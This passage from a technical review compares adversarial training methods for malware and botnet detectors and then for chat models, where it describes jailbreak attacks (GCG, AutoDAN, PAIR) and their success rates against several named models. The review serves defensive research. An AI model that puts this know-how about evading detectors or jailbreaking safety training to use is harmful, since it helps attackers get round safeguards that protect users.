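Another limitation is the maximum distance allowed for the perturbation. Chernikova and Oprea found that a Neris detector's AUC under the FENCE attack fell sharply with distance, from 0.93 at 8 to 0.77 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. The attack's success rate reached 99% at 16. An attacker who can add connections has no obvious reason to stop at 12, and a detector trained at that distance may fail beyond it.

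Training on FENCE does not always fully protect against FENCE. Chernikova and Oprea trained a detector of malicious web domains on FENCE examples at a distance of 20, which took about seven hours per pass through the data. The attack still succeeded 16.5% of the time at the same distance.

FENCE is also the least demanding of the study's realistic attacks, because it changes features rather than the traffic itself. Its rules ensure that real traffic could produce the altered features, but Dyrmishi and colleagues did not send any such traffic. They knew of no attack on botnet detectors that edits traffic directly. The result therefore applies to an attacker who pads existing traffic with extra connections. A bot author could also rewrite the program to use other ports or contact its controller less often, and FENCE makes no such changes.

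### Windows malware

For the malware experiment, Dyrmishi and colleagues assembled 17,584 Windows programs, half of them malicious. Half of the harmless programs were packed, meaning their code was compressed or encrypted. Malware authors often use packing to hide code, so a detector trained on few packed harmless programs may learn to treat packing itself as a sign of malware.

The detector was a random forest of 100 decision trees. For each of four attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues altered 1,500 malicious files or their feature vectors and retrained the forest on the original data plus the altered examples. They then ran AIMED, which edits real files, on test malware that the detector had recognized.

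Two of the training attacks were versions of MoEvA2. The standard version selects for candidates that are close to the original, are likely to be classified as harmless by the detector, and break as few of the written rules as possible. The other version, U-MoEvA2, does not take the rules into account.

| Hardened with | Accuracy, unaltered files (%) | Robust accuracy under AIMED (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
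| nothing | 90.60 | 76.25 |
| PGD | 90.60 | 76.83 |
| U-MoEvA2 (no rules) | 90.71 | 75.35 |
| MoEvA2 (with rules) | 90.60 | 75.75 |
| AIMED | 91.20 | 95.24 |

None of the synthetic examples clearly helped. The unhardened forest was tested on 1,069 files, so PGD's gain of 0.58 points amounts to about six files, and the differences between the first four rows are all small enough to be chance. Examples that obeyed the rules did no better than those that didn't, and using about four times as many synthetic examples had no noticeable effect.

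AIMED training, by contrast, cut the share of successful attacks from 23.75% to 4.76% and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered files. But AIMED was also the only attack in the test, whereas the text experiment included a second realistic attack, PWWS. Some of the 19-point gain may therefore come from the forest learning to recognize AIMED's particular edits. This doesn't explain why training with PGD and MoEvA2 didn't help, since the text classifiers gained at least a little from training on character edits.

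### Did PGD get a fair test?

PGD can't attack a random forest directly, so its examples came from a surrogate, a neural network with the same AUC as the forest. But an example that fools the network may not fool the forest. If the forest already classifies it as malware, retraining on it changes the forest little.

Chernikova and Oprea used FENCE to attack a neural network that detects malicious domains, then tried the same examples on a random forest. When the training data contained equal numbers of malicious and harmless domains, the attack fooled the network every time but the forest only 51.7% of the time. With 50 harmless domains for each malicious one, it fooled the forest 94.8% of the time. The Windows malware data were balanced, as in the first case.

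Running PGD for longer might not help. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports that the attacks that work best on a malware detector with known internals tend to transfer worse to other detectors. It also discusses earlier findings that FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, transfers better than PGD. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps, which may have fitted the examples closely to the network's weaknesses.

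The PGD examples were also much closer to the original vectors than AIMED's. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried larger budgets, but PGD's largest changes did not grow further with budgets above 0.1. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so a change that crosses none of its thresholds does not affect its answer. Small changes that add up to a wrong answer in a neural network may therefore have no effect on a forest.

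But the surrogate can't be the whole explanation. MoEvA2 needs no gradients, so it could attack the forest directly, and it failed too. Its changes were as small as PGD's, so larger synthetic changes might have helped.

### A test without a surrogate

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi et al., 2024) compared the two kinds of training on a detector that does have gradients. The detector is part of a widely used commercial antivirus product, and its input is a report of what a program did during 150 seconds in a sandbox. The report lists the files and registry keys the program touched, the commands it ran and the system functions it looked up.

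Their method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning to train a software agent, which tries edits to a report and learns from how the detector's score changes. The agent may add or replace entries but not remove them. It also can't replace the names of system functions, because this could break the program. If it renames a file, it changes the name everywhere else in the report. Successful evasions go into the training data, and the cycle runs 15 times, each time with a new agent.

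The final test used another new agent, and neither it nor the detector had seen the test reports before. The agent could change up to 1,000 entries, about as many as an average report contains. It evaded the original detector in 73.8% of attempts, often with as few as 10 changes. It still succeeded in 72.2% of attempts against the detector trained with conventional gradient-based adversarial training, but in none against the detector trained with AutoRobust. With 2,000 changes allowed, it succeeded in 80.2% of attempts against the original detector, 71.8% after conventional adversarial training and 1.6% after AutoRobust. Accuracy on unaltered programs was about 99% throughout.

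This is better evidence than the PGD result for the random forest, because the gradient-based training used the defended model's own gradients. That training still gained only 1.6 points at the smaller budget and 8.4 at the larger one. In a second version of the task, where the detector had to identify the malware family, gradient-based training made almost no difference.

AutoRobust's near-perfect scores should be interpreted more cautiously. The final test used the same kinds of edits as the training, so it shows only that the detector can learn to resist those edits. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove that the detector's robustness equals one minus the success rate of the best possible attacker using these edits. But a newly trained agent may not be that attacker, so its failure doesn't establish that none can succeed. The malware came from only three families, and it ran in a sandbox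 with no network connection, which may have suppressed some of its behaviour.

AutoRobust also edits reports instead of programs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues demonstrated the edits on running programs and checked a handful of cases by hand. They estimate that creating and running a new program for every edit would take about seven years per training session, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. A defender can work with reports alone because training needs only the report that a feasible program would produce, while an attacker has to build the program.

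MoEvA2 also followed written rules, and it didn't help. Rules only exclude impossible vectors, and many of the remaining ones may be irrelevant to a real attack. AutoRobust instead starts from the edits an attacker could make and searches for the ones that work.

### A detector updated every month

Malware changes over time, so a detector trained on older files gradually misses more new malware. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested robustness transfer on AdvDA, a detector designed to adapt to these changes. AdvDA converts each program file into an image and classifies it with ResNet-18, a standard image network.

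AdvDA combines a large set of older labelled files with a small set of new ones. It trains the network to minimize

$$L_{\text{old}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_2\,\Omega$$

The first two terms are the classification losses on old and new files. The term $\Omega$ measures how well a second network can distinguish old files from new ones using the classifier's internal representation. Keeping $\Omega$ small makes the representations of the two sets similar, so that what the classifier learned from the old files carries over to the new ones. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ were 0.5 and 0.02.

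The old files dated from March to May 2024. Each update added 500 labelled files from one month, and the test used malware from the next month. There were five such windows, the first covering July and August and the last covering November and December. In each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families were absent from the month before.

Li and colleagues hardened AdvDA by continuing its training on examples altered by two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD alters the image, whether or not any program matches the result. MalGuise edits the program itself by redirecting selected function calls through a new section of code, which contains instructions with no effect and then returns to the original program. The attack needs only the detector's score for each modified file.

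Some versions trained on altered copies of only the new files, and others on altered copies of both new and old files. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better. Each rate is an average over the five windows and three detector settings, which allowed the detector to flag 0.5%, 1% or 2% of harmless files.

| Hardened with | PGD succeeds, budget 8/255 (%) | MalGuise succeeds (%) | Unaltered malware detected (%) | Hours per update |
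| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 | 0.24 |
| PGD 2/255, new files | 99.9 | 15.0 | 68.4 | 0.71 |
| PGD 2/255, old and new files | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 | 0.90 |
| PGD 8/255, new files | 79.5 | 14.1 | 58.8 | 0.71 |
| PGD 8/255, old and new files | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 18.40 |

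Training on either attack protected the detector against that attack but gave no clear protection against the other. After MalGuise training, the detector was still completely vulnerable to PGD, even at the smaller budget of 2/255. After PGD training, MalGuise's success rate was between 10.2% and 15.0%, close to its 12.9% against the undefended detector.

PGD training transferred poorly even to a stronger PGD attack. The malware detector trained on old and new files with a budget of 2/255 missed only 3.2% of attacks at that budget but 75.9% at 8/255. The botnet detectors, trained at a distance of 12, might be similarly weak against a FENCE attack with a larger budget.

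### A baseline of 13% leaves little to measure

The finding that robustness to PGD does not carry over to MalGuise is less certain than it looks. MalGuise succeeded only 12.9% of the time against the undefended detector, so even a perfect defence could lower that rate by at most 12.9 points. The success rate also varied between months, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points.

The best PGD-trained version lowered MalGuise's success rate by 2.7 points, about a third of the 7.8-point reduction from training on MalGuise versions of the new files. Character edits achieved a slightly larger share against PWWS in the text experiment. Partial transfer of roughly that size could go unnoticed here. PGD training is unlikely to protect as well as MalGuise training, because none of the PGD-trained versions came close to it.

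In the other direction, PGD's success rate was 100% both before and after MalGuise training. Here too, a small improvement could have gone undetected, and a weaker PGD attack might have revealed it. Such an improvement would matter less in practice, since an attacker has to submit a program, not an image.

Li and colleagues attribute the low baseline to the detector's design. MalGuise changes small parts of a file, and they think that a network first trained on photographs relies more on the overall structure of the image. Making old and new files look alike may smooth out small differences further, so the search has little to guide it. They didn't test this explanation separately, but they checked that their copy of MalGuise worked. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes.

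The choice of test files probably lowered the baseline too. To compare all nine versions of the detector on the same malware, Li and colleagues attacked only files that every version had detected. One version detected 31.3% of unaltered malware, so the remaining files were mostly ones the detectors recognized with confidence, which are harder to disguise than typical malware. The test sets were also small, ranging from 54 to 541 files. In the smallest, a single evasion changes the success rate by nearly two percentage points.

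### What realistic training cost

Training on MalGuise versions of both old and new files took 18.4 hours per update, 76.8 times as long as ordinary training. Attacking the old files accounted for 17.66 of those hours, even with 30 attacks running in parallel. The extra work reduced MalGuise's success rate only from 5.1% to 3.2%, while the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught fell by more than half.

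Li and colleagues attribute the loss to edits that are specific to each program, so the altered old files represent neither ordinary malware nor the new month's malware. The procedure also replaced the original malware features with altered ones instead of training on both. Dyrmishi and colleagues kept the originals when they retrained on AIMED examples, and accuracy on unaltered files rose slightly. Keeping the originals might have reduced the loss here too.

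Attacking only the new files took far less time, about half an hour per update, because the defender needed to alter only the malware among 500 files. This brought the total to 0.76 hours, about the same as PGD training. The detector still caught 70.0% of unaltered malware, and MalGuise's success rate fell by more than half. For this detector, the realistic examples that helped most took no more time than synthetic ones.

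## Experiments with PDF and Android malware

Training on synthetic examples improved robustness to realistic attacks far more for PDF detectors than for the Windows malware detector. After Tong and colleagues retrained four PDF detectors on altered feature vectors, a realistic attack failed on at least 62% of test files against each detector. The benefit depended on what the detector measured and on which features the synthetic attack could change.

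### Four PDF detectors

A PDF file is a collection of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, that refer to one another. Following these references from the document's root gives each object a path, like a file's path through folders. For example, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to JavaScript that runs when someone opens the document.

SL2013 and Hidost are structure-based detectors, which use only these paths. SL2013 records whether each of 6,087 common paths is present. Hidost, its successor, merges paths with similar meanings and uses 961 features. PDFRate is a content-based detector that uses features such as file size and how often certain keywords occur. Tong and colleagues built two versions from 135 of these features. PDFRate-R keeps their numerical values, while PDFRate-B records only whether each one is zero. All four detectors are support vector machines, which here classify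 a vector by its similarity to selected training examples.

The realistic attack was EvadeML, which, like AIMED, runs a genetic search over real files and checks in a sandbox that the modified files still behave maliciously. It can delete objects, insert objects from harmless PDFs or swap one object for another, while many other PDF attacks can only insert.

The synthetic attack starts from the vector $x_M$ of a malicious file and looks for a vector $x$ that solves

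$$\text{minimize } f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the detector's score, which is higher for more suspicious files. With yes-or-no features, the sum counts the changed features, so changing one helps if it lowers the score by more than $\lambda$. The attack adjusts one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change helps, then repeats the search from other starting points. It has no fixed perturbation budget.

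Tong and colleagues hardened one copy of each detector with each attack, by retraining it repeatedly. EvadeML was so slow that they ran it on only 40 training files. They then ran EvadeML again on 100 malicious files kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of those files on which EvadeML failed.

| Detector | No hardening (%) | Synthetic retraining (%) | EvadeML retraining (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
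| SL2013 (structure) | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost (structure) | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate-R (content, numbers) | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFRate-B (content, yes or no) | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Synthetic retraining achieved 58% of the improvement from EvadeML retraining for SL2013 and 71% for Hidost. For PDFRate-R, it did at least as well as EvadeML retraining. PDFRate-B can't be used to measure transfer, because EvadeML never evaded it, even before hardening. This surprised Tong and colleagues, who did not establish why making the features binary made such a difference.

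Synthetic retraining worsened detection on unaltered files more than EvadeML retraining, which left it almost unchanged. After synthetic retraining, the AUC stayed at about 99% or higher, but Hidost caught noticeably less malware when it could flag no more than 1% of harmless files. PDFRate-R had a similar problem when that limit was below about 1.5%. Reducing $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.005, which let the synthetic attack change more features, made SL2013 slightly more robust but less accurate on unaltered files.

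### Conserved features

The synthetic attack could switch off any feature, including the one for a script that the malware needs. The resulting vector might describe a harmless file, but it would keep its malicious label during retraining. Training on many such vectors would tend to make a detector rely less on the script and flag more harmless files, which probably explains both the incomplete protection and the loss of accuracy.

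In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested an unrestricted gradient attack on their detectors. The attack evaded the detectors on more than 99% of feature vectors, on average, but when they turned the altered vectors into real PDFs, it succeeded on fewer than 6%, largely because the changes had broken the malicious files.

Tong and colleagues therefore identified conserved features, meaning features that an attacker cannot change on their own without breaking the malicious function. They found them by experiment:

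1. They deleted each object from a malicious PDF in turn and ran what was left in the sandbox. If the file still behaved maliciously, the object's path was not conserved.
2. They replaced each remaining candidate with an object from a harmless PDF and ran the file again. If it still behaved maliciously, they dropped that candidate too.
3. They combined the results from many files, since a path can be essential to one piece of malware and irrelevant to another. They dropped a path if the files that could do without it outnumbered the files that needed it by at least three to one. They also dropped any paths that depended on it.

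This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Most involve JavaScript or actions that run when the document opens, but the lists for both structure-based detectors also include /Pages, which harmless PDFs contain too. The method works only for yes-or-no features, so there is no list for PDFRate-R.

Ordinary statistical methods do not reliably find these features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to select the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved. A feature can be useful for detection just because malware authors are careless. For instance, they may leave the author field empty, though they could easily fill it in.

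The modified attack has the same objective, with one constraint:

$$\text{minimize } f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2 \quad \text{such that } x_i = x_{M,i} \text{ for every } i \in S$$

where $S$ is the set of conserved features. Retraining with this attack raised SL2013's robustness to EvadeML from 16% to 87%, and Hidost's from 2% to 100%. It also reduced the harm to ordinary detection, with AUCs above 99.9% for SL2013 and about 99.8% for Hidost.

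The results depend on which features are conserved. An expert might hold only the JavaScript features fixed. With that shorter list, SL2013 reached 100%, better than with the full list, but Hidost reached only 53%, worse than with no constraint. Tong and colleagues leave open how much small changes to the list affect the result.

A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features also withstood every EvadeML attack, but it was too inaccurate to be useful in practice. At a threshold where it flagged 4% of harmless files, it still missed 11% of unaltered malware.

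A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) retested the conserved-feature defence, which flagged 4.96% of harmless PDFs in a standard dataset and 12.59% in a larger, more varied one. Their own detector flagged 0.07% and 4.77%. It uses a language model to process each PDF object and analyses the references between objects as a graph, so its advantage came from better features rather than adversarial training. However, they had pretrained the language model on files from both datasets, which may have helped the detector on the larger one.

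### Attacks other than EvadeML

The search for conserved features deletes and replaces objects and checks the results in a sandbox, much as EvadeML does. Part of the gain against EvadeML may come from this similarity. Tong and colleagues therefore tested their detectors against other attacks, and the detectors hardened with EvadeML often failed:

- Mimicry+ adds content to make malware resemble the harmless PDFs that the detector finds least suspicious. It evaded the EvadeML-hardened PDFRate-R on most files, but the version hardened with synthetic examples remained robust.
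- MalGAN trains a neural network to choose harmless features to add. Robustness was 0% for most of the detectors hardened with EvadeML and 100% for every detector hardened with conserved features held fixed.
- Reverse mimicry puts a malicious script into a harmless PDF. It defeated most of the EvadeML-hardened detectors. Hidost hardened with conserved features did better but was not fully robust, since the attack can place its script on a path that Hidost doesn't record.
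- A custom attack wrote names such as /JavaScript in hexadecimal codes, which PDF readers accept but PDFRate's feature extractor missed. The EvadeML-hardened PDFRate-R withstood it on 30% of files. The version hardened with synthetic examples withstood it on all of them, and PDFRate-B hardened with conserved features on 98%.

Two details slightly weaken the comparison. MalGAN produced only feature vectors, not files, although an attacker could probably build matching files for the structure-based detectors by adding the corresponding objects. The "EvadeML-hardened" PDFRate-B was the original detector, which had needed no hardening against EvadeML.

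Retraining on a broad synthetic attack can protect a detector better than retraining on a narrow realistic one, because the broad attack explores more of the changes other attackers might make. EvadeML stops as soon as a file evades the detector, and it reuses sequences of edits that worked before. Ten rounds of retraining SL2013 on 40 files added at most 400 examples, probably concentrated on the few kinds of edit that EvadeML finds easily. A detector can learn to recognize those edits and remain vulnerable to a different combination of harmless features.

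The synthetic attack doesn't require a way to edit the file itself, so with Hidost it can change any of the 954 features that are not conserved. It also keeps lowering the score after the vector has crossed the detector's threshold. Its search region includes the additions that MalGAN makes. The synthetic attack was fast enough to run on all the malicious training files, so some of its advantage may come from using more malware. Running EvadeML on more files and with more varied searches might have narrowed the gap.

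This explanation doesn't cover the hexadecimal attack, which changes the features that training held fixed. PDFRate-B withstood it anyway, presumably because retraining had made the detector use other evidence as well. Tong and colleagues call the result surprising.

Training on a broad synthetic attack doesn't always make a model robust to realistic ones. Training on MoEvA2's rule-abiding vectors didn't help the Windows malware detector, and Li and colleagues found no clear transfer in either direction between PGD and MalGuise. Robustness can also carry over from one realistic attack to a similar one, as it did from TextFooler to PWWS.

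### Training Android detectors against a learned attacker

Realistic attacks can also differ in breadth. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on Android malware detectors. The attacks use the same edits but choose them differently. Both insert gadgets, pieces of working code taken from harmless apps. The malware keeps its own code, so it should still work, and the edits can only switch features on.

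The older attack, APG, optimizes each malicious app separately. It ranks the gadgets by how much they lower the detector's score and adds the best ones. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, a neural network that takes an app's current features as input and selects the next gadget. In the version used for hardening, the policy receives a reward whenever the detector's score falls. It trains on many apps and can then attack ones it has not seen.

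McFadden and colleagues hardened seven detectors with each attack for 15 rounds. In each REPLICANT round, they trained a new policy against the current detector, added every distinct adversarial example the policy produced during training to the dataset, and retrained the detector. With a fixed amount of policy training per round, the number of new examples fell sharply after five rounds, so they doubled the amount of policy training every five rounds.

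They tested the hardened detectors on later malware, giving both attacks full access to the detector. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the seven detectors, so lower is better.

| Hardened with | REPLICANT succeeds (%) | APG succeeds (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APG | 62.4 | 35.6 |
| REPLICANT | 9.9 | 16.3 |

Training with REPLICANT gave better average protection than training with APG, even against APG itself. The largest difference was for a linear support vector machine. Both attacks still succeeded almost every time after APG training, but each succeeded about 10% of the time after REPLICANT training. For a detector called HCC, however, APG succeeded more often after REPLICANT training (51.2%) than after APG training (46.6%).

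McFadden and colleagues attribute the average advantage to more diverse training examples. APG always makes the same choices in the same situation and tends to reuse a small set of gadgets. A policy in training tries many combinations, so the detector sees many different versions of each malicious app. The explanation is similar to the one for the PDF results, although here both attacks are realistic. Policy training may also have produced more examples, and a comparison with equal numbers of examples would show how much diversity mattered by itself.

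Even this broader training protected poorly against new kinds of edit. In another experiment, the defender trained with only half of the gadgets. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker had the same half, but 91.3% of the time when the attacker had all of them. Against detectors hardened with APG, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. Defenders therefore need to add new kinds of edit to their training as attackers develop them.

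Hardening also affected ordinary detection. McFadden and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of malware caught and the share of alarms that are correct. In the first month of testing, the average F1 was 80.4 without hardening, 77.3 after APG training and 74.8 after REPLICANT training. Averaged over three years, it was 26.7, 27.8 and 29.5 respectively. Training on the altered examples seems to have helped slightly with later malware, but all the detectors became much worse as malware changed.

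### Keeping a hardened detector up to date

The usual remedy for this decline is active learning, in which analysts label a small selection of new apps and the defender retrains the detector on them. Each month, McFadden and colleagues used the 400 apps the detector was least certain about. They also tested robust active learning, which adds one round of REPLICANT hardening on the new malware at each update. The table gives averages over three years.

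| Detector | F1 | REPLICANT succeeds (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never hardened or updated | 26.7 | 99.9 |
| Updated monthly | 49.8 | 98.2 |
| Hardened once | 29.5 | 0.1 |
| Hardened once, then updated monthly | 47.9 | 19.4 |
| Hardened at every update | 49.0 | 0.6 |

Ordinary updates restored much of the lost detection but gradually undid the hardening. Including fresh adversarial examples in each update preserved both.

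The attack success rates in the table are probably too low, because McFadden and colleagues used fixed policies from the original training period and did not train new ones against the updated detectors. A fixed policy succeeded against the once-hardened detectors 0.1% of the time, while REPLICANT averaged 9.9% in the earlier test, where it had unlimited access to the hardened detectors. An attacker who adapted to each monthly update would probably do better than 0.6%.

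### Detectors that are robust by design

A defender can also build a detector so that certain edits cannot help the attacker, which makes it unnecessary to find adversarial examples of those edits. A monotonic detector is one whose score never falls when a feature increases. Suppose the attacker's edits can only increase features. If they turn a program $z$ into $z'$, then

$$\varphi(z) \le \varphi(z') \quad \text{and therefore} \quad f(\varphi(z)) \le f(\varphi(z'))$$

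where $\varphi$ extracts the features and $f$ is the detector's score. If the detector flags $z$, it must also flag $z'$, however many edits the attacker makes.

The guarantee depends on the features. The number of imported functions is suitable if the attacker can add imports but not remove them, but a proportion is unsuitable because adding material can lower it. For example, if 20 of a file's 100 readable characters are "e", appending 100 characters other than "e" reduces the share from 20% to 10%.

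Chen and colleagues tested monotonic detectors on PDFs. Their best versions were guaranteed to flag about 99% of malicious test files no matter what an attacker inserted. But if the attacker deleted one branch of the document's tree of objects, the guarantee held for fewer than 9% of files, and if the attacker deleted two, it held for none. These detectors also flagged about 1.8% of harmless files, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary neural network.

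The monotonic detector caught only 48.8% of the files altered by reverse mimicry. This attack copies the suspicious objects from a malicious PDF into a harmless one but leaves the rest behind. The detector's guarantee covers only additions to the original malware, so it doesn't apply.

Chen and colleagues' own method computes bounds on the detector's score under every insertion or deletion within a limit, much as interval bounds do for synonyms. One network trained with these bounds was guaranteed to flag 99.7% of malicious files after any deletion within one branch and 91.9% after any insertion within one branch, with a false alarm rate of 0.56%. A strengthened version of EvadeML still evaded it on every test file by going beyond those limits, but needed up to 21 times as many edits as it needed against their other detectors.

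Gimenez and colleagues applied monotonic detection to Windows malware. They prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic detector on suitably transformed features. Their method, ERDALT, tries to learn such a transformation from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to the function CreateFile with an equivalent call to CreateFileEx. One count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, so a monotonic detector that uses the separate counts might give the file a lower score. If the detector uses their sum instead, the score stays the same.

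ERDALT puts a linear layer $A$ before a monotonic network and trains it so that $A\delta \ge 0$ for every known change $\delta$ that an edit makes to the features. Because the effects of edits add up, no sequence of these edits can lower the values that reach the monotonic network. The guarantee holds if there are finitely many possible changes and the defender knows them all, but an edit that makes an unknown change can still evade detection.

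Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks, each for up to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that the detector had recognized. Robustness in the table is the percentage of programs for which every attack failed. EMBER is a standard set of several thousand features.

| Features or protection | Model | AUC, unaltered files (%) | Robustness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER, no protection | Random forest | 96.2 | 81.0 |
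| EMBER, no protection | Monotonic trees | 92.7 | 73.5 |
| 40 features chosen by hand | Random forest | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| 40 features chosen by hand | Monotonic trees | 76.2 | 100 |
| EMBER features that known attacks never lowered | Random forest | 95.2 | 100 |
| EMBER features that known attacks never lowered | Monotonic trees | 86.7 | 100 |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5 | 100 |

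Monotonic trees gave no extra protection with the full set of EMBER features, because attackers can lower the values of many of them. With the 40 hand-picked features, no attack succeeded, but the AUC fell to 76.2%. An ordinary random forest with the same 40 features was almost as robust and much better at detecting malware, though its robustness was not guaranteed.

Adversarial training made the tree-based detectors about 95% robust without reducing their AUC. Removing the features whose values known attacks had lowered made the random forest fully robust in this test and reduced its AUC by only one point. But the defender's examples and the test attacks seem to have come from the same software package, so the results don't show how well either method would withstand unfamiliar edits.

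Research on monotonic detectors continues with *More Is Never Less* (2026), which is about attacks that only add material.

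## Experiments with language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings that get an answer anyway. A prompt that succeeds, known as a jailbreak, is an adversarial example because the model complies with a harmful request that it should still refuse. Attackers can type anything, so developers have no complete list of possible edits against which to guarantee robustness.

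Language models can be trained to resist jailbreaks with either adversarial text, which is slow to search for, or perturbed token embeddings, which are fast to compute but don't correspond to text anyone could type. Training on perturbed embeddings helped text classifiers resist synonym substitution, but someone attacking a chat model can also add text or rewrite the whole request.

### Continuous adversarial training

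*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each safety example contains a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $\hat{y}$ that an attacker would want, and a safe reply $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

The perturbation set allows a separate change $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the request, provided that

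$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every token } i$$

Xhonneux and colleagues scaled $\epsilon$ to the average length of the model's token embeddings, with settings between 0.05 and 0.3. An inner loop then takes ten gradient steps:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta^{t})\big)$$

Here $E(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for the request, and $p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the model gives the harmful reply. This search makes one particular wrong answer more likely, whereas PGD against a classifier is usually used to make the correct answer less likely.

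The outer loop updates the model to minimize the average of

$$\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{towards refusal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{away from harm}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely while the request is under attack. The utility term is the ordinary training loss on a harmless conversation, with prompt $x_u$ and reply $y_u$. Without it, the model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything. Seven of every eight training examples were harmless conversations, and the researchers limited the first two terms to keep training from pushing either too far.

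CAPO, a variant that was also tested, uses no harmless conversations. It trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful reply more strongly than the original model does, by a set margin. This keeps the trained model fairly close to the original, which is given the request without the perturbation.

### Results against written attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues hardened five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They used three main automated attacks. GCG searches for a string of tokens to append, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

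| Model | Hardened with | GCG (%) | AutoDAN (%) | PAIR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, 2B | nothing | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini, 3.8B | nothing | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7B | nothing | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr, 7B | nothing | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 |
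| Llama 2, 7B | nothing | 42.5 | 10 | 0 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 |

CAT lowered GCG's success rate by 20 to 70 percentage points, even though the perturbed requests it trained on don't correspond to any text a user could type. The two exceptions both involve PAIR, which succeeded as often against Phi-3-Mini after CAT as before and only slightly less often against Mistral. PAIR can completely reword a request, while CAT trains on small perturbations of the original.

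Some of the improvement might have come from the extra safety training rather than the perturbations. To check, Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's preference training without any perturbations. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one request in each case. With perturbations, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 points on Phi-3-Mini. The perturbations therefore seem essential, at least for CAPO against GCG. The paper reports no such control for CAT or the other attacks.

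### What the 299-fold saving compares

The paper's main compute saving is relative to R2D2, an earlier method introduced in the HarmBench paper that trains on text found by GCG. R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model, forward and backward combined, to update one adversarial example. An embedding perturbation needs 20, which is 128.5 times fewer.

Over all of training, R2D2 takes 165,632,000 passes, just over 299 times as many as CAPO (552,960) and about 708 times as many as CAT (234,000). These ratios are larger partly because R2D2 processed more harmful examples: 64,000, counting repeats, compared with 23,040 for CAPO and 6,240 for CAT. The figure of 128.5 therefore better reflects what embeddings save on each example.

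The evidence is mixed on whether CAT gives much weaker protection than R2D2. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr hardened with CAT, and on at least 40% against a similar model hardened with R2D2. A later test of both released models found the opposite, with success rates of 42.5% against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. PAIR's results vary a good deal between studies because they depend on which model rewrites the requests and how many attempts it gets.

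### A correlation based on about four models

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. They suggest that embedding attacks could measure robustness to text attacks with little compute.

The p-value indicates how many models the correlation is based on. For four data points, the two-sided p-value is exactly

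$$p = 1 - |r|$$

so a correlation of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99, gives 0.0075. With seven models, the number they trained for a related comparison, a correlation of 0.99 would give a p-value of about 0.00002. The correlation therefore probably comes from four versions of Gemma, all trained with CAPO at different settings. It suggests that settings that help against embedding attacks also help against GCG. It says nothing about PAIR, the attack against which CAT failed on two models.

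### Perturbing rewritten prompts

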